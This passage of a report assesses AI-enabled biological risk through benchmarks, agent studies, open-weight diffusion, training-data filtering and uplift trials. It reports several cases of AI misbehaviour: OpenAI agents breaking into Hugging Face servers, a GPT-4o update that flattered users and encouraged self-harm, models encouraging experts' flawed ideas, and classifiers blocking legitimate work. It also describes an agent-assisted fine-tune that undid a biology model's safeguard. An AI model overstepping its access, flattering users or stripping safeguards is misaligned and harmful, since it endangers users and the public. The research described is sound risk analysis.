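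The expert baseline differs between tests. Specialists averaged 22 per cent on the original VCT, while OpenAI gives a human average of 40 per cent for its 350 virology questions, which also came from SecureBio. A model scoring 35 per cent would be above the human average on the first test and below it on the second. Comparing models on the same questions is more reliable than claiming that a model has passed an expert level.

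The most serious objection is that a written answer is weak evidence of practical skill. AI Frontiers argues that the VCT largely meets this objection because its questions concern real problems at the laboratory bench. That is a fair reason to prefer the VCT to WMDP, but the VCT measures only how well a model answers questions for which an expert has already chosen the details. A novice whose experiment fails has to notice what went wrong and describe it before a model can help, and then has to carry out the advice.

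AI Frontiers also claims that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", reasoning that skills once confined to a few hundred virologists are now available to hundreds of millions of people. This assumes that users can perform as well as the model, but novices did not do so even on a written test. With AI help, they scored 28 per cent on the VCT, according to the Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models scored alone, although the novices may have used earlier models. They still scored above the expert average, so the model did help them.

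### How much of a score comes from computation?

Reflection AI and RAND did not measure how a model's biology scores change with the computation spent on each question. A researcher could do this by giving one model the same questions with limits of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens each and comparing the scores. Reflection AI ran each model at its highest available effort, with a limit of about 65,000 tokens per reply. In their tests of agents operating software, Lee and colleagues used the "high" setting, or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, wherever a model allowed the choice. Their results show what the models can do with generous computation, but not how much worse they would do with less.

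We therefore don't know how much a model's VCT score rises when it writes a longer reply. If the score barely changes, cheaper tokens add little, and the model already had the ability when its developer finished training it. If the score climbs steeply, the public gains ability each time prices fall, even without a new model. The closest evidence comes from Gundlach's group, which found a link between spending per run and progress on GPQA Diamond. However, only part of that test is biology, and the more expensive runs also used better models.

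More computation may help less with troubleshooting questions than with mathematics. A mathematician can often reason to an answer from what the question states, but a virologist may need to know that a particular material behaves badly under particular conditions. If the model never learned that fact, it can't get it by reasoning longer. Longer reasoning could still help the model rule out explanations or connect facts it does know, and an agent with web access could look up the missing fact if somebody has written it down. Measuring how these effects balance out requires tests that vary the amount of computation.

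### Agents that operate biological software

Agents may matter more than long answers because they can do the work instead of explaining it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop frontier models, lists what a person needs to do to use a specialised biology program. The user has to choose a suitable program, run it from a command line, format the data, write scripts, interpret the output and pass results between programs. An agent might help with all of these, which would reduce the expertise needed to use existing tools even if the agent did not advance biology itself.

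The Frontier Model Forum also expects agents to help experts, who could explore more designs and coordinate more programs than they can by hand. Both predictions rest on conversations with specialists and on other people's studies. The brief cites the RAND study for the claim that agents can already choose and run biology programs, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models from April 2026 or shortly before, four hosted and three open-weight. They first tested whether the models could choose the right program for a task. Many models scored around 80 per cent when the question named a function, such as designing a protein, whether they chose from a list of 53 programs or had to name one without a list. Scores were mostly between 30 and 70 per cent when the question described a biological goal and the model had to work out what kind of program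 it required.

Part of that drop came from refusals, which were common among the hosted models when a goal looked risky, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop may partly reflect harder material, and the study does not measure exactly how much trouble models have connecting a goal to a tool.

The researchers then asked agents to operate two programs, one that predicts which mutations would help a virus to escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of each task. The agents usually navigated the software and followed a sensible plan, but few succeeded every time. A single mistake, such as taking data from an incomplete source, often caused the failure. One model often abandoned the protein program because it wrongly assessed its computer as too weak to run it.

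Lee and colleagues suspect that a person who checked the agent's work and asked questions could have prevented many of these failures, even without knowing the program. If so, fully automatic tests underestimate what a careful user could achieve. Lee and colleagues did not test this idea, which assumes that the user can tell when something looks wrong.

The prompts also varied in how much biological guidance they contained, to represent users with different levels of knowledge. More guidance helped with one protein but made results worse with another, apparently because it directed the agents to the wrong data source. An expert user therefore had no reliable advantage in these tasks. This supports the idea that agents reduce the value of expertise in running software, but the extra guidance may simply have addressed problems the agents didn't have.

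The tasks were simple demonstrations done entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins or checked whether they would function. Design programs still produce many candidates that don't work, so researchers have to filter them and test those that remain in a laboratory.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, asked whether an agent could help someone modify a finished program, which is harder than operating one. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repeat a published experiment in which biologists had given a model of DNA sequences further training. The work took one weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760, whereas one of the biologists behind the original experiment had needed several weeks. The result showed that an agent can help a non-biologist undo a safeguard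 built into such a model.

With the agent, Lukosiute did this work without expertise in computational biology. But she was skilled in AI engineering, as Righetti and colleagues acknowledge, and she had to step in when the agent went wrong. She also had access to published training code that the biologists had lacked. There was no control group, so nobody knows how long the job would have taken her without the agent. On sequences the model had not seen in training, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk from the modified model low because better public models already exist.

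Unlike the biology tests, the study gives a price for a piece of expert software work. If computation became cheaper still, more people could afford such work. But the study suggests that a lack of biological data may be a bigger obstacle to building dangerous tools than the cost of computation. It estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the experimental results it learned from took scientists decades and about $12 billion to collect. An agent can gather published data, but if the measurements don't exist, somebody still has to make them in a laboratory.

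## How soon do frontier capabilities reach open models and privately owned hardware?

Once people can get a capability elsewhere, the company that hosts it can no longer monitor how they use it. Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models match the general abilities of a new hosted model after about three to seven months. Models small enough to run on a privately owned computer take longer, probably between six months and two years. Few researchers have measured the delay for biology, but their results also suggest months rather than years.

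### Why the biggest spenders get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer spends an amount *i* on training. Hardware turns this money into a number of operations, *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance. The performance *p* is then

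*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same spending yields a higher *p* each year.

As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach and more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget therefore tends to discover each new capability first, and has often found another by the time a smaller rival reproduces it.

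Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would cost $10,000 eight years later.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the critical period as the time before many smaller groups can reproduce a leading company's new capability, which is much the same as Toner's adaptation buffer. They conclude that leading companies should use this time to test their models for dangers, warn governments and provide defences, which they can build with better models than attackers have. But defenders can't start preparing until somebody notices the danger, and Pilz and colleagues think developers may miss some dangers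 until a model is in wide use. If a capability takes five months to spread and its developer takes three to notice it, defenders have two months left.

A leading developer's head start may offer less protection in biology than in computer security, where the developer can use its better model to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the same advantage works against disease, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for an agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. They add that specialised biology models may need little computation. An early version of AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. If a small group builds a dangerous tool first, there may be no large company in a position to warn anyone.

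Their basic model also assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. Under that assumption, someone with $10,000 would wait eight years for GPT-4's abilities in the example above. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training and pay only for inference. The wait then depends on how soon a developer willing to publish its weights catches up with the leader.

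### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI compares the dates at which hosted and open-weight models reached the same general level of ability. It estimates that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that leading closed models are less than a year ahead on prominent tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 months, but takes it from work published in 2024 and 2025.

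A model's lag can vary by subject. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Leading open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. The lag in cybersecurity shrank, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly.

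Neither figure is reliable for biology. Developers have a strong commercial reason to make models good at programming, which also helps with hacking. Far fewer customers pay for help with virology, so open-weight developers have less reason to improve quickly in that area.

These estimates may also understate how far ahead the leading developers are. They measure the lag from a hosted model's public release, but its developer has been testing it for some time before that. Some models do not reach the public at all. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. An average may also leave out the longest lags, because nobody can calculate the full lag for a capability level until an open-weight model reaches it.

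A developer can lengthen the lag on purpose. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The delay was short compared with a lag of several months, but it shows that at least one Chinese developer treats release timing as a safety decision.

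### From published weights to a private computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the best ones takes more hardware than most people own. The main obstacle is memory, because the machine needs fast access to the model's parameters to produce each token. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so 30 billion parameters at half a byte each need 15 GB.

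| Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A good gaming graphics card has 16 to 32 GB of memory. It can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at the lowest of these precisions, with some room left for the text the model is working on. That text takes up more memory in long agent runs.

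A mixture-of-experts model doesn't avoid the memory limit, because it does less arithmetic per token but still needs all its parameters in memory. Some open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most of their users rent machines or use a company that hosts the model. Hosting companies can choose to keep logs, so some use of open-weight models leaves a record.

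A private machine is also slow. One that reads 1,000 GB from memory each second can read a 15 GB model about 67 times in that second. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, it can therefore produce at most about 67 tokens a second in a single conversation. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about two and a half minutes. Few businesses would accept that wait, but an individual might, and someone who already owns the machine pays for little more than electricity.

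Smaller models keep getting better. Puri found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35 per cent on a public leaderboard fell tenfold each year. The analysis used the scores of more than 5,000 models. For each date, Puri took the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that had passed the score by then, to avoid relying on a single unusual model.

That score is well below the leaderboard's best score of 52 per cent, and the leaderboard covers only open-weight models. The trend therefore describes how smaller models came to match an ordinary level of ability, and they may match the newest abilities at a different rate. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests. The paper appeared in January 2026 but cites web pages as they stood in May 2025, so the year it describes probably ended well before publication.

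In a more direct estimate of the lag to consumer hardware, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Puri's trend suggests a longer lag of nearly two years. Going from a trillion parameters to 30 billion is a 33-fold reduction, which takes about 18 months at a rate of tenfold a year, and the open-weight lag adds four months. This calculation is rough because it applies a rate measured at a low score to the best models, and because a leading hosted model may have fewer than a trillion parameters.

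### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers behind the frontier can save time through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training their own model to produce similar answers. The answers contain the results of work that these developers would otherwise have to repeat. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it also works on hosted models.

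Outsiders find it hard to tell how much a model owes to distillation. Researchers at Graphistry, which ran a security evaluation of GLM-5.2, suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

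Cheaper inference lowers the cost of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Generating a million answers of 2,000 tokens each uses two billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens and $2,000 at $1. Falling prices for hosted models could therefore help open-weight models catch up with them sooner, an effect that can't be seen from price data alone.

Distillation might transfer dangerous biological knowledge less well than other knowledge, because when a hosted model refuses a question, the new model has no answer to imitate. Distillation could still transfer general skill at reasoning and operating software, which the new model could combine with biology learned from published papers.

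### Does biological ability arrive with the rest?

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, from August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a misuser with technical expertise and more than $1 million to spend on computation. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further to make it as capable as possible in biology, then compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

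On OpenAI's own tests, the modified gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI published the model.

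The biological lag behind o3 was thus about four months, in line with the general estimates. But OpenAI had a more worrying model, ChatGPT agent, which it had begun treating as "High" in biology a month earlier and which the study did not include as a comparison. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. On the other hand, the researchers gave the rival open-weight models no extra training, so those models may have been closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

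The study also found that taking a majority vote among repeated answers, which uses more computation, did not improve the model's scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. Voting is only one way to use more computation, so longer reasoning could still help.

Later evidence covers stronger models in less detail. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biology, said her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She gave no scores, so we cannot estimate the lag in months from her account. SaferAI, a non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

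How far open-weight models appear to lag behind frontier models depends heavily on the test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish between models. Recent progress has come mainly on difficult tasks that researchers believe are more relevant to real risks. If an evaluator uses mostly easy tasks, an open-weight model will appear to have caught up completely, even if it is still far behind on the hard ones.

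Many open-weight developers don't do this kind of testing thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. The biological ability of many published models is therefore uncertain, which makes it hard to tell when a dangerous capability first became available outside monitored servers.

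Developers that do assess their models tend to find little added risk. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", although Beam had outscored the experts on questions about human pathogens. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to a programming model, concludes that releasing the model openly is unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe from biological or chemical weapons.

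Some of these judgements rest on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. It works less well for a series of releases. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each developer has added very little, but the best score available to everyone has risen by 20 points. To detect this, an evaluator would need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the models already available.

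### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Developers cannot enforce safeguards on published weights, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some learned from the full data, and others from data without documents that seemed related to dangerous biology.

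A program flagged the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

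The filtered models had much less knowledge of the biology that the WMDP test covers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million more tokens of text about biological threats, equal to about 0.05 per cent of each model's original training data. The models still substantially resisted learning the missing material, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but nobody has shown that it makes this impossible.

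OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without this reduction. This may be because half of a large collection still contains most of the important facts. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but developers publish too little about their methods to compare them precisely.

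Deep Ignorance tested filtering only on small models, and even the unfiltered one scored about 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. A larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues note that filtering also discards many harmless documents, and medical researchers may want a model trained on them. O'Brien's group found that filtered models could still use dangerous information in the text they were given, which matters more as agents get better at searching the web.

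The method also depends on developers choosing to use it. It doesn't affect models that are already public, and a single capable model trained on unfiltered data would give people an alternative to the filtered ones.

### The dispute over open weights

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and let outsiders find and fix its flaws. They also said that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

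That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Its staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. A vaccine researcher could face the same difficulty if a misuse classifier blocks a legitimate question about a virus.

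Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, published a reply within days. On the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, he wrote that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run any kind of model.

Safety research partly supports the companies' case for open release. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model, and O'Brien's group published the Deep Ignorance models so that others could study them. Guerra also calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem. But much of this research would be just as useful on a model that is a year old.

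The argument about defence is weaker in biology than in computer security. A company can often repair a flaw in its software within days of finding it, so a model that helps find the flaw contributes much of the work needed to fix it. Most of the work of defending against a biological threat remains after a model has identified it.

Releasing a model's weights is also hard to undo. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after its release, the developer can publish a warning but cannot recall the copies.

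Developers can also use staged release, discussed by Casper and colleagues, in which they give people partial access to a model and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough to run more tests on a model like GLM-5.3, but RAND (2026) expects some defences against AI-enabled biological attacks to take years to build. Few developers would hold back a model for that long, because it would be out of date by the time they published it.

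## Does access to a capable model make a person able to do dangerous biology?

A private copy of a capable model adds to the number of possible attackers only if people can do more with it than without it. In the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to complete a demanding series of tasks than novices with only the internet. AI does, however, help novices a great deal on written questions about similar biology. Newer models also give better advice than those in the trial. There is much less evidence about whether AI helps trained scientists.

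### How researchers measure uplift

The standard method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might choose AI, and researchers could not tell whether AI or motivation had made the difference. The internet-only group shows how many people would have succeeded without AI. If 60 per cent succeed with AI and 55 per cent without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

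Researchers also express uplift as a ratio, which can give a different impression. If the share of people able to do a task rises from 1 to 2 per cent, it has doubled, but only one more person in a hundred can do the task. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many more people could do harm.

Participants work on a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skills. Making parts of a real weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Hindustan Times. But a proxy covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway that also includes obtaining materials and releasing the agent. She says testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

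### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

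Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse classifiers turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were assigned to groups.

The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

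Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

A difference of one person is very weak evidence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

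The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the tasks after the first, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

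After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction in success, although the model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps. Researchers who already know the results can more easily choose a method that favours a particular conclusion, but the alternative models here gave similar overall estimates.

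Small gains could compound over several tasks. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. The trial did not show such a large effect. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain on the core sequence was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The cost of tokens did not limit these novices. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost $14 at $10 per million. People who used more tokens were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Extra use may still have helped, because those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

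Some conditions in the trial were easier than an attacker's. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. Others were harder, since participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask other people for help. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

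Righetti also reports that the result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Less comfortingly, a few novices in both groups succeeded, and he told the Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss this.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, identifies wrong advice from the models as a cause of the novices' failure. The participants' conversations with the models showed that such advice was common, including on work that needed only a computer. Many people had taken the result as proof that the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

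One such step was choosing the right materials for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 chose the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the laboratory work.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that, in their final attempt, 27 of the 60 people had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 per cent.

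If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This is a generous estimate, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the lab. Even with the right plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Bad advice and lack of practical skill both seem to have mattered.

Better models can remove only the first of these problems, and they have begun to. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but that depends on what novices do with the improved advice. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

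### Novices answering written questions

Novices gain much more from AI when the task is entirely on paper or on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI with SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did one longer computing task, with or without AI.

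Novices scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with AI and 5 per cent without it, while specialists averaged 22 per cent. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, while experts scored 31 per cent. Experts did better on routine molecular biology, scoring 33 per cent against 25 per cent for novices with AI.

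Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is still a large gain.

The comparison with experts somewhat overstates the novices' performance. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so their scores do not show how well a specialist could do with a model's help. The VCT result also depends on only ten novices, although each answered many questions.

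AI did not help on one virology design task, where novices scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. Everyone had received the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read for the answer rather than search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding and assembling published information. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

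Novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, about twice the score of the novices who had AI. Most participants tried to check the answers they received, but when people with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

### Why written and practical results diverge

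A novice at a laboratory bench has to pick out the relevant details, which a test question already provides, and may not know the words for them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not know what to ask next.

Medical advice lets us study this problem separately from manual skill. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do. Those who used AI chose no better than those who relied on the usual sources, even though the models do very well on tests of medical knowledge. Participants often did not know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good advice with bad.

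That trial required no hands-on work, so at least some of the gap between a model's test score and its usefulness must come from the conversation between the model and its user. People may get better at these conversations, and developers may design models that ask for details users leave out.

Written tests also give partial credit, whereas a single mistake can make a laboratory project fail. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only about a 6 per cent chance of completing all three, so a model can help with many steps and still leave most projects unfinished.

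Text may also be a poor way to teach some of the work. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had only those participants' descriptions of what they saw. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet group, which had no models, grew more convinced that models would have helped.

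### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

People who doubt that access to a model is enough argue that lab skill takes time to practise, and a model cannot do the practice for a novice. Success rates in the first task of the Active Site trial, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, were so low that the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on after a day. Very few people in either group completed the core sequence. If this kind of skill limits most novices, even free, perfect advice would only modestly increase the number of capable attackers.

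Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that much of what a technical project needs can be put into words, so a model can pass it on. They cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemical work, and earlier efforts to write down how laboratories do difficult virology. They also questioned three models from 2024 about one demanding laboratory project and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user, and that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security.

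The extremist's case shows that such a person can succeed, but not how often others try and fail. It also comes from chemistry, so it is weak evidence about how hard it is to work with living cells. Two scientists conducted the conversations, and they could judge the answers and ask good follow-up questions. The Active Site novices had newer models but often came away with wrong advice. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is therefore more persuasive about what a model can explain than about what a beginner can do with the explanation.

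Jasper Götting of SecureBio gives another reason to doubt that models cannot learn tacit knowledge. He suggested to Transformer that people call some knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold that many facts, which would explain why models do well on troubleshooting questions. This explanation does not apply to muscle memory.

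The two sides may be talking about different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by SecureBio scientists, arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
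| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the skills at the top, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students compete each year in a contest to engineer biological systems.

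Most of those students had teachers and working laboratories, so the numbers show how many people can learn with supervision. The Active Site trial is a better test of learning alone, and it partly supports the essay. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although experts had expected beginners to find it hard. Few participants completed the other core tasks, which supports the sceptics, but less strongly now that the transcripts have shown how much of the advice was wrong.

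The essay and the transcript analysis are not fully independent, because SecureBio worked on both and Mak is an author of each. The main disagreement is over whether a dangerous project requires the skills in the lower rows. Trials with harmless proxies can show how quickly people learn, but not which skills a real attacker would need.

### Trained scientists

Trained biologists can spot bad advice from a model, describe a failed experiment precisely and carry out the next attempt properly. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. But trained biologists also need the model less, so it may add little to work they could have done anyway.

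Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped people with doctoral-level expertise work much faster and write better virology procedures than experts using only the internet, the Hindustan Times reports. But every procedure contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a laboratory. In another Anthropic test, experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and even the best plans had flaws. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas.

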